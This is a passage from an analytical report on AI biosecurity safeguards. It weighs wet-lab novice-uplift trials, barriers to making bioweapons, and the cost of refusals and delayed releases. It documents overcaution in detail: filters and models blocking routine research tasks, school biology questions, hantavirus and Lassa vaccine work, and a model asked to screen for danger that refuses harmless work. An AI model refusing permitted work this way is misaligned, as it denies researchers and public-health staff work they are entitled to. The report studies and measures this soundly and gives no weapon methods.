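Even if the model made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would happen about a quarter of the time. The task was also too easy to separate the groups well, and staff helped people who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the trial a pilot. A Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter was less careful, saying the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The trial is most useful for its observations of how people used the model, which are relevant to hands-on skill.

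### Materials

Neither trial tested whether a novice could obtain the materials, because both laboratories supplied them. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider reagents and common equipment accessible to people with modest resources, unlike the fissile material for a nuclear weapon.

Active Site's trial did test a smaller part of the problem, whether novices know which materials to request. For the DNA task, the model group submitted its first list of materials sooner than the internet group, but got the list right at about the same rate. The models often suggested the wrong materials. A better model could remove that difficulty even if novices' hands-on skill stayed the same.

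Practitioners see materials as one obstacle among many. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. She accepts that AI can help people plan purchases to avoid oversight. How well the materials barrier holds therefore depends less on the novice than on whether suppliers check what they sell and to whom.

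### Equipment and access to a laboratory

Besides owning equipment, a would-be attacker would also have to use it for months without anybody asking questions. Two of Olvera's experts gave very different estimates of how many Americans have both the access and the skill to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more if the private sector is included. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70.

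Montague's estimate shows where AI could and couldn't change the total. He started from 400,000 to 700,000 people with relevant training. He assumed that one in ten has the specialised knowledge, that one in ten laboratories has the right equipment, and that one in a hundred people could work unsupervised for long enough. Taking the lower starting figure:

400,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 40

If an AI adviser supplied all the missing knowledge, the first fraction would become 1 and the range would rise tenfold, from 40–70 people to 400–700. That increase matters, but the total would still be small compared with the number of people who could consult the model, because the model can't provide a suitable laboratory or stop colleagues from noticing. The calculation also includes only trained scientists and technicians. A novice would face the same obstacles without already working in a laboratory.

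The exact numbers don't warrant much confidence. The two experts disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person working at night. If Sharkey is right on both points, lack of access stops far fewer people than Montague thinks.

Contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying clients, could weaken this barrier, and so could automated laboratories that take instructions over the internet. Either could spare a client the cost of equipment and much of the manual work. Olvera names robotics and automated laboratories among the developments that could reduce the competence an attacker needs. But the companies that run these laboratories can check clients' identities and question their orders. The barrier would then depend on those checks, and a careless company could remove it for many clients at once.

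### Hands-on skill

Romero-Severson and colleagues call skill one of the main barriers that stop novices from making biological weapons. Active Site's results complicate this claim. Growing human cells is a classic example of a skill that people learn from a mentor, but 42 of the 76 people in the internet group learned it without one. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that such tasks are hard because they depend on tacit knowledge.

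Results fell furthest short of expectations in DNA assembly. Based on pilot work, the researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group and 85.5% of the model group would succeed, but only 18% and 16% did. The task requires manual skill, but people must also analyse genetic sequences and choose materials, and the models frequently got both wrong.

This makes the trial less reassuring about later models than its headline result suggests. A model with better knowledge would change little if novices had failed mainly because of clumsiness, but it might help those who failed because the model gave them bad information to get further. The trial doesn't show how many of them would then have failed at the next physical step.

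Early attempts to teach manual skill through images or video, the most obvious method, went badly. When the Los Alamos researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Its confident instructions also included made-up equipment features, such as a red button to press on machines that had none. Switching to o1 and text seemed to solve this problem, although users then complained that long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision and video to be essential to an AI laboratory assistant for people with little skill.

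YouTube's popularity suggests that people learn things from watching somebody work that they don't learn from a chat window, which can support the view that hands-on skill still stops novices. But much of this teaching is already free to anyone, and an assistant that could watch a novice's hands and pick the right demonstration might make it more useful.

### Whether the barriers will last

People who expect the barriers to last can point out that the trial was far easier than a real attempt. Active Site provided a legal laboratory, working equipment, safety training and an inventory. Participants didn't have to hide, and they carried out the tasks separately, not as one process. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project this way. Making a virus is also not the same as using one as a weapon.

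Olvera adds that bioweapons are bad weapons for almost any purpose, because an attacker can't aim or time an outbreak. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. This is good evidence that attacks are rare, but weaker evidence that attackers lack the ability, since they may prefer other weapons. How rarely people try still matters for the size of the risk, because a barrier prevents few attacks if nobody attempts one.

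Those who expect the barriers to fall point first to the limits of an eight-week trial. An attacker could take longer, and might learn to use models better than participants did after four hours of training. With more time, the model group's lead in the intermediate steps could lead to more of its members finishing. Hong and colleagues themselves say their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

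They can also cite the UK AI Security Institute, which reports that current models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to Transformer, the Institute also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. That is compatible with Active Site's result, because some novices there succeeded with a model and some without one. To learn whether the model made the difference, we would need to know how many people tried, how many succeeded and how a similar group did without it. The Institute also writes that non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow as well as to produce, which supports the other side.

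Models may weaken the skill barrier by changing the laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made one procedure 79 times as efficient. A more efficient procedure might still work when done sloppily. But a novice would still need some skill to carry it out, and the efficiency gain doesn't show how much.

No published wet-lab trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026, so the best evidence predates systems such as Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls its result a snapshot of mid-2025 capabilities. That result does not prove that today's triggers are false alarms, but newer models' higher test scores are not enough reason to dismiss it, because the models in the trial already scored very well on biology tests and novices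 still got little help from them in the lab.

The practitioners have a good case that access to a laboratory will outlast the other barriers, since better advice doesn't provide it. The case that hands-on skill will remain a barrier is weaker than it was before the trial, because so many people learned to grow cells from videos and web pages. Not knowing what to order or which design to use is the least durable barrier, because models are improving fastest at answering those questions.

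### Findings that would settle the matter

To show that a current trigger is false, researchers would need to repeat the trial with many more people and with current models that have their safeguards removed. If novices without a model succeed as rarely as they did in 2025, each group would need more than 300 people, about four times as many as in Active Site's trial, to give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trigger would look false if few people in the model group finished and the interval for the difference between the groups stayed below a limit set beforehand. Generous conditions, such as a free laboratory, would make this result more convincing, because people who fail under them are unlikely to do better in a garage.

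A single trial can't show that safeguards were triggered early. Researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with successive models to see when novices who use a model start to outperform those who don't. Before a gap appears in the overall results, we might expect the model group to pull ahead on the intermediate steps and then on the hardest single task.

A trial would be convincing evidence that the safeguards were triggered correctly if many more novices completed a series of connected steps with a model than without one, starting with obtaining harmless stand-ins for the materials and access to equipment. Independent experts would also have to agree that the whole process was about as hard as a dangerous one. They could never check this by letting novices try the dangerous process, so the judgment would always rest partly on their opinion.

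Both groups might also succeed often. In that case the need for hands-on skill would no longer stop novices, but the model wouldn't be the reason, and blocking its answers would prevent little. Prevention would then depend mostly on suppliers and laboratories.

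## Counting the legitimate work that safeguards block

If blocking a model's answers prevents little harm, a decision-maker needs to know how much useful work the blocks stop. Take the earlier example of a classifier that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, when 1 biology request in 100,000 is malicious. The number of harmless requests it blocks for each malicious one it catches is:

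(99,999 × 1%) ÷ (1 × 90%) ≈ 1,100

Some of these assumptions affect the result much more than others.

| Assumptions | Harmless requests blocked for each malicious one caught |
|---|---|
| As above | 1,100 |
| The classifier catches every malicious request | 1,000 |
| The classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% instead of 1% | 110 |
| 1 request in 10,000 is malicious | 110 |
| 1 request in a million is malicious | 11,000 |
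| The classifier blocks every biology request | 100,000 |

Wrongly flagging a tenth as many harmless requests improves the ratio tenfold, while catching the last 10% of malicious requests barely changes it. The last row roughly matches how Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.

Nobody outside the companies knows how rare malicious requests are, and the companies only know about the ones they notice. Hundreds of users have asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. According to Common Dreams, a September 2026 Anthropic report described five suspicious cases over eight months. Neither figure comes with a total number of biology requests to divide by, so the 1 in 100,000 is a guess. The researchers behind Anthropic's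 five cases also don't look like novices. Anthropic suspected that they had ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, had deliberately hidden their identity and location, or both.

A classifier with a high ratio can still be a good one. Blocking 1,100 harmless requests is justified if it also stops a request that would have led to an epidemic, but it is hard to justify if the person who sent the malicious request could never have finished the laboratory work.

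### Research tasks that the filters stopped

The 1% in that example is invented, and measured rates run from almost zero to nearly 100%. Some of the high rates come from tests of AI agents, models that can run software, read data files and work through a task in many steps. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 107 biological research tasks. Of these, 61 are routine tasks adapted from published studies. In one, the agent has to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles developing an antivenom. The other 46 are fictional and conceal a hazard. For example, a user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic.

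Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each combining one of ten models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with the software that runs it. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Claude Opus models refused the most of both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than those with a concealed hazard, and the gap grew as the work required more laboratory containment, at least up to the second-highest level. The researchers counted about a tenth of the 5,136 runs as not blocked because they produced no usable result, so the true refusal rates could be slightly higher.

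In most configurations, most refusals came from the company's filter, which blocked requests before the model had reasoned about them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

Configurations that refused many routine tasks also refused many dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to the wording of a request instead of the biology in it. The correlation by itself is weak evidence for this, because a cautious company would block more of everything even if its filter could judge the biology accurately. Better evidence is that the filters stopped routine tasks full of words such as "pathogen" more often than dangerous tasks without them. But the experts who wrote the dangerous tasks had avoided obvious warning words and hidden the danger in attached files,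 so the test's design helped produce that gap.

Asking the model itself to judge danger can also block legitimate work. In a second version of the test, Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to decide whether a task should go ahead. GPT-5.5 and Grok, xAI's model, caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself now refused 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter had already blocked. These figures are preliminary because the filters let so few runs through, but they suggest that a model asked to look for danger will also see it in harmless work.

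### Why another benchmark found few wrongful blocks

In the same month, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reported that most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of 144 benign biology questions, each asked ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, 76.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. Several other Claude models answered between 86% and 89%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, rounds the lowest score to 75% in its summary, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, and calls wrongful refusal "a minority failure mode". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar results for a further set of models. Beam responded as expected to 97.2% of the same benign questions, and the models it was compared with did so for between 97.7% and 100%.

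The choice of models explains little of the disagreement, because both tests included several of the same models. GPT-5.5 answered roughly 98% or more of BioTIER's benign questions, but it and its filter refused about 44% of the routine research tasks in the other test.

Much of the difference probably comes from the type of task. Each BioTIER item is a single question with a single graded answer, whereas an agent may need dozens of steps, and a refusal at any one of them can end the task. If each step had a 2% chance of being blocked, a 20-step task would have a 33% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.98^20). This assumes the steps are independent. In practice, a filter that allows a topic at the first step will often allow it at the next, which would lower the figure.

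BioTIER's benign questions also tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, while the routine research tasks ask for detailed work and often use the vocabulary of virology or toxicology. Wintermute and colleagues chose these tasks because they might set off a filter, so their block rates apply to research that sounds risky. Someone who studies photosynthesis should expect far fewer blocks.

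The two groups also disagree about which requests are harmless. Wintermute and colleagues call a task routine if a published study would have needed it, though they add that such tasks aren't "perfectly safe". Marshall and colleagues asked experts to agree on what the general public should be able to learn. They put 149 questions into a separate category of research with potential for misuse, which includes general methods for engineering viruses and for measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. They think a model should answer these questions only for verified researchers. BioTIER therefore counts a refusal to answer an unverified virologist as correct, but it is a wrongful block under the definition used here.

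That choice of labels affects one of BioTIER's more hopeful results. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after several weeks, it refused 73.5% of the questions that they think it should refuse, up from 45.5%, and answered almost as many benign questions as before. They conclude that a model can become safer without becoming less useful. But the extra refusals were spread across topics, including research questions that verified scientists are supposed to get answers to. Some of the increase in the refusal score may therefore come from blocking legitimate research.

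Each benchmark's makers have an interest in the subject. LatchBio, which helped to build BioSecBench-Refusal, makes software for biologists. Its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle on his use of AI for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle is a co-author of the benchmark, so his complaint isn't independent evidence. SecureBio works to prevent biological catastrophes, so it pays close attention to what information models reveal. These interests may have influenced which requests each group chose to test, but they don't make the measurements wrong.

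BioTIER's rates are a better starting point for a school or a general health service, and the rates from Wintermute and colleagues are a better one for a virology laboratory that uses agents. Neither set of questions is a sample of what people actually ask. Suppose that 95% of biology requests resemble BioTIER's benign questions, of which a system blocks 2%, and that 5% resemble the routine research tasks, of which it blocks 44%. The system would then block only 4.1% of all requests, but more than half of those blocks would fall on the 5% that look like professional research.

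### The part that a novice trigger caused

Some of these refusals would have happened without any trigger. Of every 100 routine tasks, OpenAI's filter stopped 40 and let 60 through to GPT-5.5, which refused 4 of them, or about 7%. If the model would also have refused 7% of the tasks that the filter stopped, then the filter blocked about 37 tasks in every 100 that the model would not have refused. The true number is probably somewhat lower, since the model may have been more likely to refuse the tasks that the filter stopped. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology, a level that its framework defines by how much a model helps novices, so a novice trigger could explain most of those blocks.

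BioTIER allows a rough comparison between two Anthropic models released on the same day in 2025. Claude Opus 4 had the company's stronger protections, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the ordinary ones. Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the questions that Marshall and colleagues think models shouldn't answer for a member of the public, and Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. The models differ in other ways, but Marshall and colleagues attribute the pattern to the stronger protections. Opus 4 was also among the models that most often refused benign questions. A novice trigger therefore seems to greatly change what a model will answer and to block some harmless requests close to the boundary.

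### Claude Fable 5's launch filter

The broadest filter so far came with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had long blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons and was no longer certain this was enough. For the time being, it would send most requests about biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Most of the resulting wrongful blocks were therefore deliberate. Anthropic later said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

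The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test, used 120 simple multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked with Fable 5 (of 15) | Blocked with Opus 4.8 (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 0 |
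| Virology | 11 | 0 |
| College chemistry | 9 | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The answer is in school textbooks and would not help anyone build a weapon.

The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many of the eight subjects involve biology or chemistry. In the four that do, the filter blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. These rates are uncertain because each subject had only 15 questions. Blocking 15 out of 15 in high-school biology, for example, is consistent with a true block rate anywhere from about 78% to 100%. The filter blocked four more questions in high-school biology than in virology, a difference that the write-up emphasizes but that could easily be due to chance.

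The test also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection, ran each once, and reached the model through one program, Claude Code, at one point in time. Anthropic could change the filter at any time without changing the model. The write-up wrongly treats the blocks as misfires, since Anthropic had intentionally made the filter this broad. The result is still believable as a record of how broad the filter was, because it matches Anthropic's own description.

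Other published rates for the same filter look contradictory at first. Anthropic's early data showed its safeguards triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that figure includes blocks for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects what outside testers found:

- Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, saw Opus 4.8 take over on about 8% of tasks.
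- The makers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%.
- Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

These figures are compatible because each was measured on a different mix of questions. If 3% of all sessions concerned biology and the filter interrupted every one of those, Anthropic would accurately report a rate of 3%, yet biologists would be unable to use the model for their work. Estimating how much the filter disrupts research therefore requires the rate for research requests. An average that includes everyone using the model for programming or letters is of little help.

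How much legitimate work a block prevents also depends on how well a fallback model handles the request. Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A working fallback therefore makes up for most of the lost performance on exam questions. On the harder work in Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that the filter diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may explain only part of the gap.

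According to The Batch, Anthropic's own programs fell back to Opus 4.8 automatically, while developers who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. The informal test still produced error messages instead of answers, even though it ran in one of Anthropic's own programs. According to its write-up, one such error can stop a job in which several agents work together.

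The launch filter was in force for about six weeks before Anthropic narrowed it on 7 August. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and restored access at the end of the month, as AP reported. That ban concerned cybersecurity, so the weeks offline don't count against the biology filter.

Even in those six weeks, only part of the blocked legitimate work can be attributed to a novice trigger, because Anthropic built the broad filter partly to stop well-resourced attackers. The only other reason it gave in its launch post was that models had become better at real scientific work. That reason could apply to novices too, but Anthropic's example was a specialist's problem, predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy.

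In the informal test, Opus 4.8 answered all 60 of the same questions in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology under Anthropic's ordinary safeguards against novices, which were equivalent to ASL-3. Zero blocks in 60 questions is consistent with a true block rate of up to about 5%, far below Fable 5's 72%. If Anthropic had worried only about novices and kept the narrow classifier, nearly all of Fable 5's blocks would have disappeared. Anthropic might have wanted a somewhat broader classifier for a stronger model anyway, so the exact share of blocks due to the novice trigger is unknowable. But attributing all of the launch filter's blocks to that trigger would greatly overstate how much legitimate work it blocked.

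### An outbreak and a vaccine

The best-known complaint about a blocked researcher comes from a hantavirus outbreak in the spring of 2026. Passengers on a cruise ship from Argentina fell ill with the virus, which rodents carry and which can kill people. Fortune (2026) reported in May that three passengers had died and that about two dozen Americans had been on board. Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during the outbreak.

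It leaves out the most useful details: which model the researchers used, how long the block delayed them and whether another tool gave them what they needed. It is also unclear how they came to be using Claude. The CDC belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, which had told its employees that they could no longer use Claude, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. ChatGPT and Gemini remained available to them. The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct important work, but nobody could estimate from it how many hours were lost.

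Its timing suggests that the safeguards involved were the ones for novices, because the outbreak became known in early May and Anthropic didn't launch Fable 5 until June. Members of the public met similar blocks in May with older models. An anonymous forum user, pell, reports in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that the filter paused the chat after they asked Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. General questions about the virus got through. Another user's chat with Sonnet 4.6 was also paused after they asked for a forecast of hantavirus cases in the United States.

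Those two models did worst on BioTIER's benign questions, so the anecdotes fit the measurements. In both chats, Anthropic's message offered to continue with Sonnet 4, an older model that the company had not put under the stronger protections. One commenter defended the blocks, arguing that nobody can tell an amateur disease researcher from a would-be bioterrorist without an interview. That describes the problem fairly, but it supports checking who people are at least as much as blocking their questions.

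In the other case, a researcher wanted to answer the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged in the country. The researcher planned to use the genetic sequences of strains circulating in Nigeria to choose fragments of the virus that a vaccine could present to the immune system. By the researcher's account, ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and restricted their answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave much more help. The researcher used it to finish the designs and is ready to test them in the laboratory.

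In this case the researcher lost the time it took to try other systems, and any quality by which DeepSeek's help fell short of what they wanted, but no vaccine was lost. The block also prevented little, because the same information was available from a model with weaker safeguards. BioTIER suggests that this is common. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose parameters anyone can download, answered 95.2% of the questions that Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse for the general public.

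People who work on diseases such as Lassa fever are also more likely than most biologists to be wrongly blocked, because filters often look for the pathogens that threaten their region. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to let their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

### From blocked requests to hours lost

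A laboratory or a developer can make a first estimate of the cost by multiplying three numbers:

hours lost = number of requests × share wrongly blocked × hours lost per block

Suppose that a laboratory gives an AI agent 200 tasks a week, that the safeguards block 40% of them, and that each block costs somebody 15 minutes of rewording the request or finding another way:

200 × 40% × 0.25 hours = 20 hours a week

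If safeguards blocked 40% of its tasks, the laboratory would lose 20 hours a week, or half of one person's working week. OpenAI's filter blocked that share of routine tasks in the tests by Wintermute and colleagues, so the figure suits a laboratory whose work sounds risky. At 2%, which would be typical of BioTIER's benign questions, the same laboratory would lose one hour a week.

The result must then exclude work that would have been blocked without the trigger. If the model's own training would have made it refuse 3 of every 40 blocked tasks anyway, as in the estimate for GPT-5.5, the trigger accounts for 18.5 of the 20 hours. If a separate safeguard against expert attackers would have stopped the same tasks, the novice trigger's share could fall to almost zero.

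The time lost per block is the least reliable of the three numbers, because none of these tests measured it. If a fallback gives a usable answer after one minute, 80 blocks a week would take up about 80 minutes. If no other tool can do the work and a person has to spend two hours on each task, the same blocks would take up 160 hours, or four full-time jobs. A laboratory could get a more reliable estimate by recording what its staff do after a block for a few weeks. This is fairly easy and would improve the estimate more than another benchmark would.

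The same method shows how much time other people lose for each malicious request caught. At 1,100 wrongful blocks per catch and 15 minutes per block, they lose about 275 hours. Whether that loss is justified depends on how likely the malicious request was to lead to harm.

The block rates come from tasks selected because they might set off a filter, and most biologists rarely do such work. Multiplying the rates by the number of biologists in the world would therefore overstate how much legitimate work is blocked.

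The method also misses some losses altogether, and the largest is probably research that nobody attempts. Suppose staff at the laboratory get tired of refusals and give the agent only 100 tasks a week instead of 200. With the same block rate, the measured loss falls from 20 hours to 10. But 60 of the 100 abandoned tasks would have gone through, and if each had saved half an hour, the laboratory loses another 30 hours a week that a count of blocks doesn't include, which doubles its real loss to 40 hours. The count also leaves out a scientist who chooses a different project because the tools won't help with the first one.

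The harm from a delay also depends on when it happens. Losing an afternoon in the first days of an outbreak might change who gets traced or treated, but in most weeks a laboratory can make up the time. A filter can also lower the quality of the work by diverting part of a job to a weaker model, since the person may not notice and may trust a worse answer. Claude Code, for instance, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, and even professional testers had to search that log to find it.

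Other omissions make the estimate too high. People learn which wording gets through, so a block that once delayed them 15 minutes may later delay them two. Some blocked requests came from idle curiosity, and some would have produced a wrong answer that wasted more time than the refusal did. A laboratory could catch the larger errors in both directions by comparing how many biology tasks its staff gave the model before and after the safeguards changed, and by asking staff which projects they had dropped.

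## Pricing delayed releases and shifts to competitors

A novice trigger can also keep a model off the market until its safeguards are ready. Everybody then has to wait, including the programmers and accountants who would never have asked the model about a virus. A first estimate of the cost is:

cost of a delay = gain per user per week from the new model over the old one × number of users who wait × weeks

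The gain is the easiest of the three to exaggerate, because people keep the old model while they wait and lose only the improvement. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports Anthropic's claim that the model behind Fable 5 made parts of drug design about ten times as fast and produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. If those parts take up 10% of a project's time, doing them ten times as fast saves 9%, so eight weeks without the model would set the project back by about five days.

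In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026, an anonymous biologist explains why the savings might be this modest. The biologist argues that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, which a more intelligent model can't replace by reasoning. If so, a delay sets biology back much less than the tenfold figure suggests. But the biologist also argues that frontier models could save millions of lives, in which case even a short delay would do serious harm.

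The loss from a delay also depends on whether later models are delayed too. Suppose a model would have been its developer's best for 12 weeks, but it comes out eight weeks late and its successor arrives on time. Users then lose two thirds of the model's benefit, and nothing after that. If every later release also slips by eight weeks, users lose some benefit in each generation.

### A delay for everyone or a filter for some

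Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its broad biology filter to avoid a delay of "weeks or months".

If one unit is the gain that all users together get from a week with the new model, they lose 8 units in an eight-week delay. If a filter instead diverts 5% of sessions to the old model for eight weeks, they lose 5% × 8 = 0.4 units, a twentieth as much. The 5% is an upper limit for Fable 5's biology filter, because the figure The Decoder reported also includes cybersecurity blocks.

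Biologists bear almost all of the smaller total. For simplicity, the table assumes that they account for the whole 5% and that the filter diverts everything they ask.

| | Eight-week delay | Eight weeks of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 8 units | 0.4 units |
| Loss to each biologist | Eight weeks of the gain | Eight weeks of the gain |
| Loss to everybody else | Eight weeks of the gain | None |
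| Total loss if biologists gain 20 times as much as others | 15.6 units | 8 units |

Biologists lose the same amount with the filter as with the delay, however much more they gain from the model, and everyone else is better off with the filter. The total loss from the delay is always larger by the 7.6 units that other users would lose.

Users could still lose more from the filter than from the delay if the filter stayed in place longer. That could easily happen, because a developer whose model is already earning money has less reason to hurry. If biologists gain 20 times as much as others, users lose one unit of benefit a week to the filter, and after about 16 weeks they have lost more than they would have from an eight-week delay. If biologists gain the same as others, reaching that point takes 160 weeks.

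Anthropic narrowed the filter within nine weeks of the launch. The filter still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. If the 85% cut in biology fallbacks applied to the full 5% of sessions, 0.75% of sessions would still go to a weaker model. Over a year, the loss would be about 0.4 units, the same as from eight weeks of the original filter. But a delay would probably have ended with the same narrower filter, so this remaining loss is no reason to prefer the delay.

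If the trigger was false and novices were the only concern, the developer could have released the model without a delay or a broad filter.

### Which delays a novice trigger caused

The delay the trigger adds depends on how the developer organises the work. Suppose a developer needs eight weeks to prepare biological safeguards and six weeks to prepare cybersecurity safeguards. If it works on both at once, the trigger adds two weeks, because the model would have had to wait six weeks anyway. If the same staff must do one job after the other, the trigger adds the full eight weeks.

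The best-known delays of 2026 shouldn't be counted against the rule about novices and biology, because dropping it wouldn't have shortened any of them. Anthropic said it couldn't make its Mythos model public because the model outperformed people at some hacking tasks, according to pharmaphorum. Fable 5 was unavailable in June after a US export-control order, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported. OpenAI paused some work on its model Astra in August because it couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

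A better candidate is gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't add safeguards to the copies afterwards. OpenAI delayed the release twice. ActuIA reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the June delay to an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time, so that delay had nothing to do with weapons. In July, a few days before the planned launch, he postponed it again for further safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark on why the standard was so high: "This one can't be deprecated". The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late.

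Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model further to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It practised tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to a web browser, and hacking challenges. The resulting version was still weaker than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that even this version hadn't reached "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

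The novice trigger therefore never fired for gpt-oss. At most, the three weeks went to checking whether it should fire, and cybersecurity tests may account for some or all of them. OpenAI would need time for such checks with any threshold it took seriously, including one that never produced a false alarm.

The three-week delay also hurt users less than it might seem, because other companies' models were available. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released on 25 July, scores 145.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two may be equally capable, and gpt-oss suited people who wanted a smaller model. But most people who were waiting could have downloaded something comparable. A fair estimate of the harm from a delay therefore compares the new model with the best alternative available to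 users, not just with the developer's previous model.

It is hard to find a release that was clearly delayed because a novice trigger fired. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 all came out with their biological safeguards already on. If preparing those safeguards took extra weeks, the delay came before outsiders knew of any release date. A developer may also avoid a delay by starting the work early, as Anthropic did before Opus 4.

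### Where blocked users go

When users have alternatives, a delay hurts them less and costs the developer more. When Fable 5 returned in July, people posted screenshots of it balking at questions about mitochondria and about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, NDTV Profit reported, and one complaint also promoted a rival chatbot. We can't tell from threats on social media how many people left.

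If the people who leave are mostly biologists, the developer may not lose much revenue. For example, if 3% of subscribers rely on the model for biology and a fifth of them leave, the developer loses 0.6% of its subscriptions. It could lose a larger share of its revenue if the customers who leave include drug companies with large contracts, but programmers have no reason to leave over a biology filter.

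A delay for everyone puts much more revenue at risk. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open-weight models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. An eight-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

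Anthropic argues from the same concern in its scaling policy. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, it writes, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This argument serves Anthropic's commercial interest, which doesn't make it false, but it applies mainly to long pauses. Anthropic itself says the situation hasn't arisen yet, and a biology filter that annoys a few per cent of users is unlikely to cause it.

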